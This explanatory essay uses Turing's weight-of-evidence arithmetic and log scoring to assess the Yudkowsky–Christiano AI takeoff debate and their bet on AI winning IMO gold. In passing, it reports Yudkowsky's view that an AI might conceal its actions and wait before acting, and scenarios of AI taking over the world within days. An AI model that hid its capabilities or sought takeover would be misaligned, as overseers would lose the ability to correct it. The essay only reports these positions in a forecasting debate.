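# Bayes points and likelihood ratios in the AI takeoff debate

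## What a Bayes point is, and what the takeoff debate is about

A Bayes point is a unit of credit for prediction. Strictly, it is one bit of evidence for one forecaster or hypothesis over another, meaning that the first gave twice as much probability as the second to what happened. People also use the term loosely for any credit for having been right. The name comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief given new evidence. The phrase is used mostly on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI, and in the circles around it.

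People there award such points in arguments about takeoff, the passage from AI at about human level to AI far beyond it. The gradualist view, whose best-known defender is the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that takeoff will be continuous and that weaker AI will have large, visible effects before it. The discontinuity view, held by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, is that the decisive jump may come abruptly, with little economic change beforehand. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) that a gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to bring governments in. If takeoff were abrupt, researchers would need to have a theory of how to control superhuman AI ready beforehand, without having tested it.

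### The dispute over takeoff

Yudkowsky debated AI takeoff at length with the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, on a blog they shared. In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson (2008) summarized Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it. A machine can rewrite all of its own source code, which humans cannot do with their brains. A mind that works on improving itself improves faster as it gets smarter, and whatever grows faster eventually wins, however far behind it starts. So within a few days, a single computer might go from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

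Yudkowsky argued that evolution produced brains and brains produced science, but neither evolution nor the brain changed much as a result; people today have the same brain structures as the first farmers. If an AI redesigned itself, its improvements would make it a better designer. He argued that its progress would therefore be either flat, if it were too weak to improve itself much, or explosive, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. Hanson reasoned from the record of economic growth. In a later blog post, *Foom Debate, Again*, he pointed out that dozens of factors affecting growth have come and gone over the last few million years, while growth rates have jumped suddenly and lastingly only three times. One more new factor, even self-modifying software, is therefore unlikely to cause a fourth jump unless there is some special reason to expect it.

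In 2008, Hanson tried to derive testable claims from Yudkowsky's theory, for instance that the largest accelerations in history should coincide with the arrival of natural selection and of human culture. Yudkowsky replied that it had not occurred to him to derive predictions of that kind. He thought the chain of reasoning from his theory to the fossil record was too long and too disputed, and said he tried to make predictions about AI only where the question looked easy. Hanson answered that he could not imagine having much confidence in abstractions without data to connect them to. Both positions are defensible. A theory can be true without predicting most observable events, but someone who gives no probabilities for those events can neither win nor lose points on them.

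Christiano took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that a worse version of any technology is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first, and that a slightly worse version of extremely powerful AI would already have an enormous effect. He granted that nuclear weapons are a large exception to the historical pattern. The essay also gave the debate its standard test. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Likewise, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. World output doubled about every 25 years when Alexander wrote, which is roughly 3% growth a year. A four-year doubling means about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%, so gradualists claim that the world economy will pass through the 19% stage on its way to the 100% stage. Older definitions used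 the takeoff's duration instead. For example, the research group AI Impacts cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days.

In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through the essay line by line and then debated it with Christiano. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), records the main arguments. Yudkowsky was willing to argue that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counted as that one-year doubling. He mainly expected growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He granted that there is always some precursor, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has even 10% of the impact. His example was chimpanzees, which have at least 95% of the human brain's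 design but far less than 10% of the human effect on the planet. He also argued that regulators might keep useful AI out of the economy for years, and that an AI not yet able to conceal its actions completely would have reason to wait.

Christiano's essay had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change could produce large gains in those abilities. AI companies would be working directly on making AI useful, so they should find such gains early and a few at a time. Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano had shown that AI might develop differently from human evolution, and had then treated smooth progress as the default. Neither man was certain, and according to Alexander, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

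Before takeoff, the doubling test could settle the argument only in the gradualists' favor. Everybody would see a four-year doubling if it came first, but the opposite result would arrive only with the takeoff itself, and on Yudkowsky's view nobody would be left to record it. Neither has happened so far. Yudkowsky and Christiano therefore looked for earlier events on which they disagreed, with little success, because both expected to forecast the next few years by extending existing trend lines. Their forecasts did differ on one question, when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano said at the time that he wanted predictions on record so that in five years the two sides would not both claim in hindsight that events had favored them.

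### From odds to bits

The arithmetic behind a Bayes point is older than the computer, and one of its clearest expositions comes from Alan Turing, who used it to break ciphers. Turing, in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a paper from the Second World War that editors typeset and released in 2015, starts from odds. If an event has probability *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of one in five is odds of 1 to 4. Bayes' theorem, which Turing called the factor principle, then takes a simple form:

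posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of one hypothesis against another before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

In his own example, Turing considers whether a certain man died of heart failure, using figures he admitted were probably wrong. By these figures, one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. Turing gives three facts about the man, each more common among men who die of heart failure than among other men.

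| Evidence | Probability if heart failure | Probability if another cause | Likelihood ratio | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He died in his bed | 2/3 | 1/4 | 2.67 | 1.42 |
| His father died of heart failure | 2/5 | 1/6 | 2.40 | 1.26 |
| His bedroom was on the ground floor | 1/2 | 1/20 | 10.00 | 3.32 |
| All three together | 2/15 | 1/480 | 64.00 | 6.00 |

If the three facts are independent of one another, both among men who die of heart failure and among men who do not, the ratios multiply to 64. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 4 by 64 gives 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%.

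The last column gives the base-2 logarithm of each ratio, in bits. A ratio of 2 is one bit, a ratio of 1 is zero bits, and a ratio that favors the other hypothesis is negative in bits. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can add the bits from the evidence to those from the prior odds. The prior odds of 1 to 4 are −2 bits and the evidence adds 6, for a total of +4 bits, which is 16 to 1 again.

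How much one bit of evidence should change someone's probability depends on their starting odds. Someone with Christiano's two-to-one odds for a gradual takeoff who received one bit of evidence for the discontinuity view would move to even odds, from 67% to 50%. Someone who started at a thousand to one would move to five hundred to one, from about 99.9% to 99.8%.

Turing measured evidence in decibans. A deciban is a tenth of a unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale, and about three make a bit. I. J. Good, Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, explained in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979) that the name comes from Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' score sheets were printed. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence", a term the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878. Good thought that a deciban, or perhaps half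 of one, was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can notice, and he hoped that doctors and lawyers would some day reason in these units.

Turing's warning about one of his codebreaking examples also applies to the takeoff debate. He imagined three intercepted messages that all have the letters V and G in the same two places, and asked whether a rule of the cipher put them there. His prior for such a rule was a guess, about one in five million, but the chance of the letters matching by accident was easy to compute, and he arrived at odds of about 60 to 1 in favor of the rule. He then warned that the argument was somewhat fallacious, because it allowed only two possibilities, a permanent rule or pure chance. The rule might hold for only one day, or VG might stand for a common pair of letters such as TH. Similarly, a likelihood ratio between the gradualist view and the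 discontinuity view compares only those two. If an event had a probability of 2% under one view and 1% under the other, the first would gain a full bit, but an event so unlikely under both should raise the question of whether a third view would have predicted it better. Turing also guessed the prior but computed the likelihoods by counting letters, whereas in arguments about AI the likelihoods are often guesses too.

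Good also reported a result of Turing's on how much these scores vary. Evidence favors the true hypothesis on average, or at worst is neutral, but a single batch can fall far from that average. If the weight of evidence for the truth follows a normal distribution, its variance is twice its mean, in units based on natural logarithms. A set of events expected to yield one bit for the true view will then favor the false one about 28% of the time, so a lead of a point or two is weak evidence about who is right. Even a set expected to yield five bits will favor the false view about 9% of the time.

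### Scoring two forecasters

The scores so far belong to hypotheses. Scoring people requires a rule for scoring their probability forecasts, and Yudkowsky's essay *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* derives one from first principles. Suppose a light flashes red, blue or green, and a player spreads a dollar of play money over the colors. If the payoff is the amount on the winning color, the player does best by exaggerating. When red comes up six times in ten and blue and green twice each, an honest spread of 60, 20 and 20 cents earns 44 cents a round on average, while putting the whole dollar on red earns 60. A proper scoring rule is one under which honest probabilities earn the most on average.

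Several scoring rules are proper, so the essay also requires that the total score not depend on whether two flashes count as one prediction or two. Suppose the player gives 60% to green on the first flash, and 25% to blue on the second if green came first. The joint probability of green then blue is 15%, so the score for 15% must equal the score for 60% plus the score for 25%. The essay concludes that only a logarithm has this property. In bits, the two scores are −0.74 and −2, which add up to −2.74, the base-2 logarithm of 0.15. All scores are negative or zero, and the forecaster whose score is closest to zero has done best.

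The rule itself is older, and *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) credits it to a 1952 paper by Good. *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* (2022) reaches it another way, by strengthening an old proof that the logarithm is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to the actual outcome. That property suits disputes like this one, in which people tend to care how much probability each side gave to what happened, not how they divided the rest.

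Now take two forecasters and one event. Ann gives it 60% and Ben gives it 15%. If it happens, Ann scores −0.74 bits and Ben −2.74, and the difference is 2 bits. The likelihood ratio between them is 60/15, or 4, whose logarithm is also 2 bits. This is no accident, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of the ratio:

log₂ *p*(Ann) − log₂ *p*(Ben) = log₂ [*p*(Ann) / *p*(Ben)]

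*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) states the identity in general form and equates the difference with Good's weight of evidence. If the event does not happen, the probabilities are 40% and 85%, and Ben leads by 1.09 bits. The two possible awards can differ in size, and both are fixed once the two probabilities are stated.

Logarithmic scoring penalizes overconfidence heavily. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecast of 70% earns a better average score than a forecast of 90%, although both miss by ten points. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

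Polson and colleagues also use a guarantee that limits how much a partisan can gain by waiting until the running score looks good and stopping there. If Ben's probabilities are correct, the chance that Ann's likelihood ratio over him ever reaches some level *c* is at most 1/*c*. Ann therefore has at most a one in eight chance of ever leading Ben by three bits (8 to 1), however long the count runs and whenever the scorer stops. The guarantee covers forecasts made in sequence, each before its outcome, with every result entered, so it doesn't protect against someone who picks the events afterwards.

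The quality of the numbers also matters. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) writes Bayes' rule in additive form, with posterior log-odds equal to prior log-odds plus weight of evidence. It notes that a ratio computed from models deserves the name "weight of evidence" only if it is calibrated, meaning roughly that its size matches what the evidence warrants. Two people can always subtract one score from the other, but the difference is evidence about how AI develops only if their numbers faithfully express the hypotheses they defend.

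### What people mean by the phrase

People who use the phrase do not agree on what it means. When someone on a forum asked for a link explaining "Bayes points" to outsiders, the replies gave three different meanings. One user took the term literally. If Alice gave the evidence twice the probability that Bob did, she gets one point, and if each of them holds to a fixed hypothesis, this is simply Bayesian updating about the hypotheses. Another thought it meant gaining credibility by calling something ahead of time. A third understood it as praise for truth-seeking character, such as when someone proposes a new theory of AI alignment and then writes a long post on why it is deeply flawed. One participant admitted to not understanding the term well, and another person suggested using "credibility" or "predictive accuracy" instead for the second meaning.

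Christiano and Yudkowsky used both the literal sense and the sense of credit for calling things early in their exchanges in late 2021. Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to give a 20% chance to surprising developments that he himself gave 5%. After five such cases in which nothing happened, Christiano would "get a bayes point". This is nearly exact in the literal sense, since each non-event has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and five independent ones multiply to 2.36, which is 1.24 bits. Yudkowsky urged Christiano to write up his view of the next five years. He thought it would be better if the two turned out to disagree, but if they agreed, Christiano would still "get to be right and collect Bayes points". In the literal sense, Christiano would collect none from Yudkowsky, because two forecasters who give an event the same probability have a likelihood ratio of 1. He might gain on other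 people who had expected something else, but nobody had written down those people's probabilities.

Only the literal meaning of "Bayes point" supports an update of a definite size about takeoff. Credit for calling something early supplies half of a likelihood ratio, because it leaves out the probability the rival gave the event. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance earns 4.2 bits over a rival who gave it 5%, but less than a tenth of a bit over a rival who gave it 85%, and the forecast looks equally impressive in both cases. A run of such successes may be a reason to listen more closely to the forecaster, but that is a judgment about the person, and nobody knows how large it should be. Credit for character is even further from the literal meaning. Someone who publishes the flaws in their own theory gives others a reason to trust their reports, but neither view of takeoff made that more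 likely.

A valid award therefore requires at least a defined event and a probability for it from each side. An event is defined if people who disagree about everything else could still agree, from wording fixed in advance, on whether it happened. The doubling test more or less meets this standard, but "the world will be going crazy" does not. Each probability must be a number given before the outcome. In the same exchanges, Yudkowsky wrote that he "wouldn't be especially surprised" if machine translation jumped to newly accessible domains, and Christiano answered that he was not sure what the phrase meant. It could mean 5% or 40%. If the jump happened and a rival had said 2%, the award would be 1.3 bits at 5% (a ratio of 2.5) or 4.3 bits at 40% (a ratio of 20).

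## Scoring an event when both sides gave numbers: the Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano have one disagreement on record that meets this standard. Each gave a probability that by 2025 AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students. On each of two days, contestants have 4.5 hours to solve three problems. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42. Graders give partial credit sparingly, and roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold, according to *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

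### How words became numbers

In November 2021, while Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for something to disagree about, Yudkowsky suggested that he might be more optimistic than Christiano about theorem-proving software. Christiano answered that the IMO Grand Challenge, to build an AI that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, was "significantly more than 5 years away". Yudkowsky wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" if AI solved a string of theorem-proving problems in 2023 and met the IMO challenge in 2024. Christiano gave gold in 2024 about a 1% chance and asked for Yudkowsky's probability. If it was only 2%, he said, they should probably discuss something less extreme.

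The arithmetic supports him. If Yudkowsky had said 2% and Christiano 1%, a gold medal would have earned Yudkowsky one bit. No gold, the far likelier result, would have earned Christiano about 0.015 bits, so they would almost certainly have waited years to learn very little.

A commenter then mentioned that forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, put the chance of the challenge being met by 2025 at about 8%. Yudkowsky replied that his own probability was at least 16%, and that he would have to look into the question before saying how much higher. His general reason for optimism was that existing theorem-proving algorithms seemed odd to him and might be one key trick away from working much better. But he later acknowledged that he got the 16% by doubling the Metaculus forecast.

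Christiano raised his estimate for 2024 further, to perhaps 2%, and gave less than 4% for the end of 2025, still without having looked at any problems. When he went through recent contests, he found that he had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold. The 2012 and 2015 contests, in particular, looked possible for a machine with some luck. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022) gives his final figures as 8% for gold and 4% for the stricter event of solving a contest's hardest problem.

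Yudkowsky's figure was still only a lower bound. A forecaster who has said "at least 16%" can claim to have meant 40% if the event happens and 16% if it does not. Christiano guessed that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two in credit for a gold medal. He asked Yudkowsky to state a higher number in advance if so, because Christiano would then get more credit if there was no gold medal. After emailing Yudkowsky, Christiano treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

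### The size of the award

Christiano's post defined the event as an AI built before the contest being able to win gold at it, under the contest's time limits, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. The table gives the awards for the final pair of numbers and for two other pairs, one using Christiano's earlier 4% for gold and the other using 30%, a personal estimate from a commenter on the post.

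| Christiano | Rival | If gold, award to the rival | If no gold, award to Christiano |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.16/0.08 = 2, or 1 bit | 0.92/0.84 = 1.095, or 0.13 bits |
| 4% | 16% (Yudkowsky) | 0.16/0.04 = 4, or 2 bits | 0.96/0.84 = 1.143, or 0.19 bits |
| 8% | 30% (the commenter) | 0.30/0.08 = 3.75, or 1.91 bits | 0.92/0.70 = 1.314, or 0.39 bits |

Looking up old problems therefore saved Christiano one bit, half of what he might have lost. He changed his number within a week and without any news about AI, so that half depended on his knowledge of the Olympiad.

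The two possible awards differ so much because both men thought gold unlikely. The difference didn't favor either man, since each could expect a similar gain by his own probabilities. Christiano could expect to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky about 0.05. Both knew that the question would probably teach them very little, and Christiano wrote that he would have preferred a larger portfolio of bets.

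Yudkowsky's one-bit advantage also measures only his lead over Christiano. On the logarithmic score, a gold medal gives Yudkowsky −2.64 and Christiano −3.64, while someone who had said 50% would get −1. Some people probably did give forecasts like that. One commenter on the post believed that most people working in deep learning would go higher than 16%, and Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the unusual opinion. On Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a trader reported pushing the price for gold down from 58% to 40% soon after a market opened. Early prices in a small market are poor evidence of what informed people believe, but these were well above both men's numbers.

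### What an observer should do with one bit

Christiano wanted to use the bit to update a mixture of experts, which is a forecast that averages several forecasters' probabilities according to weights. If Yudkowsky, at 16%, and Christiano, at 8%, start with equal weights, the mixture gives gold a 12% chance. Once the result is in, the weights are updated by Bayes' theorem, with forecasters in place of hypotheses. Each man's weight is multiplied by the probability he gave to that result, and the weights are then rescaled to add up to one. After a gold medal, the products are 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08 for Yudkowsky and 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.04 for Christiano, so their weights become two thirds and one third. After no gold, the weights become 47.7% for Yudkowsky and 52.3% for Christiano.

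Betting leads to the same weights. Kelly betting means choosing stakes to maximize the expected logarithm of one's wealth. Suppose each man starts with 1,000 credits and bets this way. They will agree on a price of 12%, at which Yudkowsky stakes 45 credits against Christiano's 333. If an AI wins gold, Yudkowsky ends with 1,333 credits and Christiano with 667, a ratio of 2. If none does, Yudkowsky ends with 955 and Christiano with 1,045, which puts Christiano ahead by a factor of 1.095. A commenter working through a similar example used odds of 9 to 1 and got 1.08 for the second case. The exact odds are 88 to 12, or about 7.3 to 1.

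Another commenter objected that this change was far too large because neither man had put much effort into the question. The commenter said observers should shift their relative trust by a factor of about 1.05 after a gold medal and 1.005 after none. Someone who began by trusting both men equally would move to 67% for Yudkowsky with a factor of 2, and to 51% with a factor of 1.05.

Christiano largely conceded. He had originally told readers in his post to give Yudkowsky twice his weight after a win, but he moved that passage to a footnote and agreed that it was unreasonable as a prescription. He gave two reasons for updating less. First, observers already have other evidence about both men, and it is not independent of this bet. Second, the bet compared a few hours of each man's thinking, which is only imperfect evidence about whose model of AI is right.

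An observer can arrive at the factor of 1.05 by assuming a 7% chance that the gap between 8% and 16% reflects a real difference in understanding, and otherwise assigning both men the same 12%. The factor after a gold medal is then 12.28/11.72, or about 1.05, and the factor after no gold is about 1.006. The two factors the commenter proposed are therefore consistent with each other, and they amount to a belief that the gap was mostly noise. A gold medal provides exactly one bit of evidence for the 16% forecast over the 8% forecast, but it is weaker evidence about which forecaster understands more, and how much weaker is a matter of judgment.

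Christiano revisited his estimate before the 2025 contest, in a long comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He called his first estimates a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field; he had been at the IMO in 2008. He was also at a disadvantage because Yudkowsky had picked the topic on which they disagreed most. Christiano thought that overestimating the difficulty, together with a wish to stay consistent, had kept his final figure too low.

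### The results

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, had solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. Humans had first translated the problems into a formal language. According to the company's announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quotes, one solution took only minutes, but the rest needed as long as three days.

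When the market price for gold was 69%, a LessWrong commenter suggested that Yudkowsky could now expect more than half a bit. The expected score was indeed 0.69 × 1 − 0.31 × 0.13 = 0.65, but neither side had won anything yet. Christiano had ruled out credit for bronze or silver in 2022 unless Yudkowsky gave a probability for those medals, and Yudkowsky had not. Christiano had put them at perhaps 20%, without much thought. If Yudkowsky had also said 20%, the silver medal would have earned neither of them any credit.

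A year later, in July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, earning a gold-medal score of 35 points out of 42. Willison reports in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions without tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Google DeepMind then announced the same score on the same five problems with a version of Gemini. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the IMO's president confirming Google's result.

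The threshold for gold that year was 35 points. If no system had solved a fifth problem, Christiano would have received 0.13 bits.

### Testing the wording

Christiano's comment on the market, which he wrote before anyone had seen the 2025 problems, also explained how he would judge the bet. Proofs could be formal or in ordinary language. He would give no partial credit, and the system had to finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. Both companies reported keeping to that limit. It would have disqualified the 2024 systems even if they had solved another problem.

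The original Grand Challenge required developers to open-source the AI before the first day of the contest. Neither OpenAI nor Google did this, so their results would not have counted under that rule. Yudkowsky and Christiano had both dropped the requirement in 2021. Yudkowsky said he was forecasting whether the technical capability would exist and had no opinion on whether anyone would publish it. Christiano said he did not care whether the AI was open-source.

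Christiano used "built before the IMO" to mean that by July 15, 2025 the software had to be written, the computers had to exist, and someone had to have chosen the settings for the attempt. A company could not adjust the system after seeing the problems, or make a hundred attempts and report the best one. It could let the system explore many approaches at once if an automated rule chose among them. Outsiders could not check all of this, so Christiano said he would give the benefit of the doubt to any attempt within a week of the contest that showed no sign of such adjustment. OpenAI announced its result on July 19 and Google on July 21.

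The mathematician Terence Tao was less willing to extend that benefit. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, he pointed out that students who barely reach bronze might reliably win gold if they had more time, worked as a team or submitted only their best answers. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand. His warning applies mainly to OpenAI, which graded its own model. Christiano had said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. The bet also required only one qualifying system, so Google's officially graded result could settle it alone.

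The deadline was the least clear part of the bet. Yudkowsky had written of the capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. Traders on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* argued about the difference for months. More than three years after the bet, Christiano guessed that he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky's 16% referred to that easier event, the ratio is 16/10, or 0.68 bits. The published numbers for the stricter event still give one bit.

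The market was to resolve to "yes" if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. A later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* reports that it did so "with Paul confirming". Paul, who lost the bit, accepted the result, so the award is unusually well documented.

### The hardest problem

Mowshowitz thought the outcome was not entirely clear-cut, because much of Christiano's doubt had been about the hardest problem, which no AI solved. Christiano had set a rule in advance for identifying that problem. It would be problem 6, unless problem 6 was geometry, or problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. In either of those cases, it would be problem 3.

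In 2024, problem 6 was a functional equation, which is algebra, and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 3. AlphaProof solved problem 6 but not problem 3. Someone who took the last problem as the hardest might have thought Christiano's 4% event had happened, although the three-day running times would have been another reason to doubt it. In 2025, problem 3 was number theory and problem 6 was combinatorics, so the rule selects problem 6, which neither company's model solved.

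Christiano's 4% event therefore did not happen. Awarding Bayes points for this would require Yudkowsky's probability for the same event, which he never gave, although Christiano had invited him to bet on it. Yudkowsky's 16% for gold can't be used instead, because winning gold and solving the hardest problem are different events, and people who knew the contest disagreed about which was more likely. One commenter thought solving the hardest problem was more likely, because the rule might pick an inequality that a computer could solve mechanically. A former contestant who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought gold was much more likely. Replying to the first commenter, Christiano estimated a 10% chance that such an inequality would appear in one of the four contests and a 50% chance that a serious effort would then solve it. Multiplying these gives a 5% chance from such inequalities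 alone, more than the 4% he had stated for the whole event.

The missing number could matter a lot. If we assume, for simplicity, that any AI able to solve the hardest problem would also win gold, Christiano's figures imply a probability of 8% − 4% = 4% for what actually happened, gold without the hardest problem. The table shows the award for that outcome under three invented values for Yudkowsky.

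| Yudkowsky's probability for the hardest problem (invented) | Implied probability of gold without it | Ratio to Christiano's 4% | Award to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14% | 3.5 | 1.81 bits |
| 8% | 8% | 2 | 1 bit |
| 12% | 4% | 1 | 0 bits |

Anyone who uses the hardest problem to enlarge or cancel Yudkowsky's bit has to choose a row of the table, and nothing he wrote at the time determines which one. The bit for gold stands because both men had given a number for gold.

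AI solved a complete set of Olympiad problems one year after the bet's window closed. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported a perfect score at the July 2026 contest for a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote. ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026) reports the same score for a system from Huawei. Christiano's forecast ended in 2025, so these results don't lower his score.

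### How hard the 2025 problems were

After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the gold medals revealed little about progress in AI capabilities. The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, on a scale where 5 is easy and 50 is "brutal".

| Problem | Field | Difficulty | Solved by both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Yes |
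| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Yes |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Yes |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Yes |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | No |

An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 contest had five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty, and only one other year since 2000 had as many. The sixth was rated 50, one of only three since 2000 with that rating. The contest therefore showed that the models' ability lay somewhere between 25 and 50, and most of that was already known. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and in May 2025 Google had announced that a Gemini model had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. Epoch AI also read the proofs and found that the models mostly followed the obvious route, as human contestants do. It did find their reliability impressive, since each model submitted one answer per problem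 and got five right without a logical gap.

Mowshowitz took the medals more seriously because the companies had won them with language models that used no outside tools and, in OpenAI's case, had little training specific to the contest. Before the contest, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI had given AlphaProof a 70% chance of winning gold, mostly by grinding through an easy set of problems, but he had not expected language models to write proofs this well so soon. The bet did not cover that surprise, because a specialized theorem prover would have counted just as much.

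Yudkowsky keeps the bit despite Epoch AI's argument. Both men had to allow for uncertainty about how hard the problems would be, and Christiano did so explicitly. His main worry was that a fairly traditional theorem prover would win gold in a lucky year, and he thought that solving only the types of problem that suit machines would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. But an easy set of problems makes the medal weak evidence that AI had improved faster than he expected. Better evidence is his own remark, shortly before the contest, that public progress in AI mathematics since the bet had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

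## Deciding whether a person or a worldview is being scored

Yudkowsky won the bit for one forecast of one event. People who bring up the bet usually want it to support something larger, either trust in Yudkowsky as a forecaster or the discontinuity view itself, but it is much weaker evidence for both.

Measuring a person's general reliability takes a long record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups against 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and a reader who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. This is a reason to give less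 weight to the superforecasters' next dates for AI milestones. It is weak evidence about takeoff, because someone can misjudge how fast AI will improve and still be right that it will improve continuously.

A good forecast supports a claim about takeoff only to the extent that the claim produced the forecast. For the Olympiad, that connection was weak, since one forecast came from Metaculus and the other from old problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in. He thought it had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods of theorem proving. The bet could not test trend extrapolation, because there was almost no trend. It also did not test whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, which is close to the core of the gradualist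 view, because few people had invested in theorem proving.

### A man is not his camp

With his one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, Christiano is a gradualist only relative to Yudkowsky, as *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes. His own post on the bet puts the chance at 30%. His forecast of any event is therefore a weighted average of what he would expect before a gradual takeoff and what he would expect before a fast one. For the gold medal:

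8% = 0.7 × P(gold | gradual) + 0.3 × P(gold | fast)

This single equation cannot determine both probabilities. It holds if a gold medal has a 4% chance under a gradual takeoff and a 17% chance under a fast one, which would make a gold medal strong evidence for a fast takeoff. It also holds if those chances are 10% and 3%, and then a gold medal is strong evidence for a gradual takeoff. Christiano loses the same bit to Yudkowsky in both cases.

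People also make the opposite mistake and hold a person to whatever they think follows from his view. In a comment on the bet, Yudkowsky listed several developments that he thought were likelier in Christiano's universe than in his own, including programmers who earn $10 million a year. Christiano replied that he did not expect there would ever be many of them. Anyone who deducted points from Christiano because no such programmers had appeared would be scoring Yudkowsky's picture of gradualism. Similarly, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI might take over within 6–12 months. That warning is about dates and does not by itself put him in the other camp.

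### Predictions that need an auxiliary assumption

Neither view of takeoff predicts the result of a mathematics contest on its own. To get from the view to the event, its holders need an auxiliary assumption, a further belief about the particular field. For the Olympiad, it could be Yudkowsky's idea that theorem-proving software was one key trick away from success. Call the worldview W, the event E and the assumption A. If W makes a difference to E only through A, then

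P(E | W) = P(E | A) × P(A | W) + P(E | not A) × P(not A | W)

Suppose gold had a 30% chance if the trick existed and a 2% chance if it did not. Suppose also that someone reasoning from the discontinuity view would give the trick a 50% chance of existing, and someone reasoning from the gradualist view would give it 40%. All four numbers are invented.

| | Discontinuity view | Gradualist view |
|---|---|---|
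| Probability that the trick exists | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Trick exists, and AI wins gold | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.150 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.120 |
| No trick, and AI wins gold anyway | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012 |
| Total probability of gold | 0.160 | 0.132 |

The likelihood ratio between the worldviews is 0.160/0.132, or about 1.2, which is 0.28 bits. The ratio between the two men is two to one, or 1 bit. On these numbers, the other 0.72 bits reflect differences unrelated to takeoff, such as how hard each man thought the Olympiad was.

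Even if an event proved that the trick existed, the ratio in favor of the discontinuity view could not exceed 0.5/0.4, or 0.32 bits, because the two worldviews give the trick similar probabilities. For the gold medal to count as a full bit for the discontinuity view, gradualists would have had to give the trick a chance of about 21%. The size of the award therefore depends mainly on how much the assumption's probability differs between the worldviews, and in this case nobody stated either probability.

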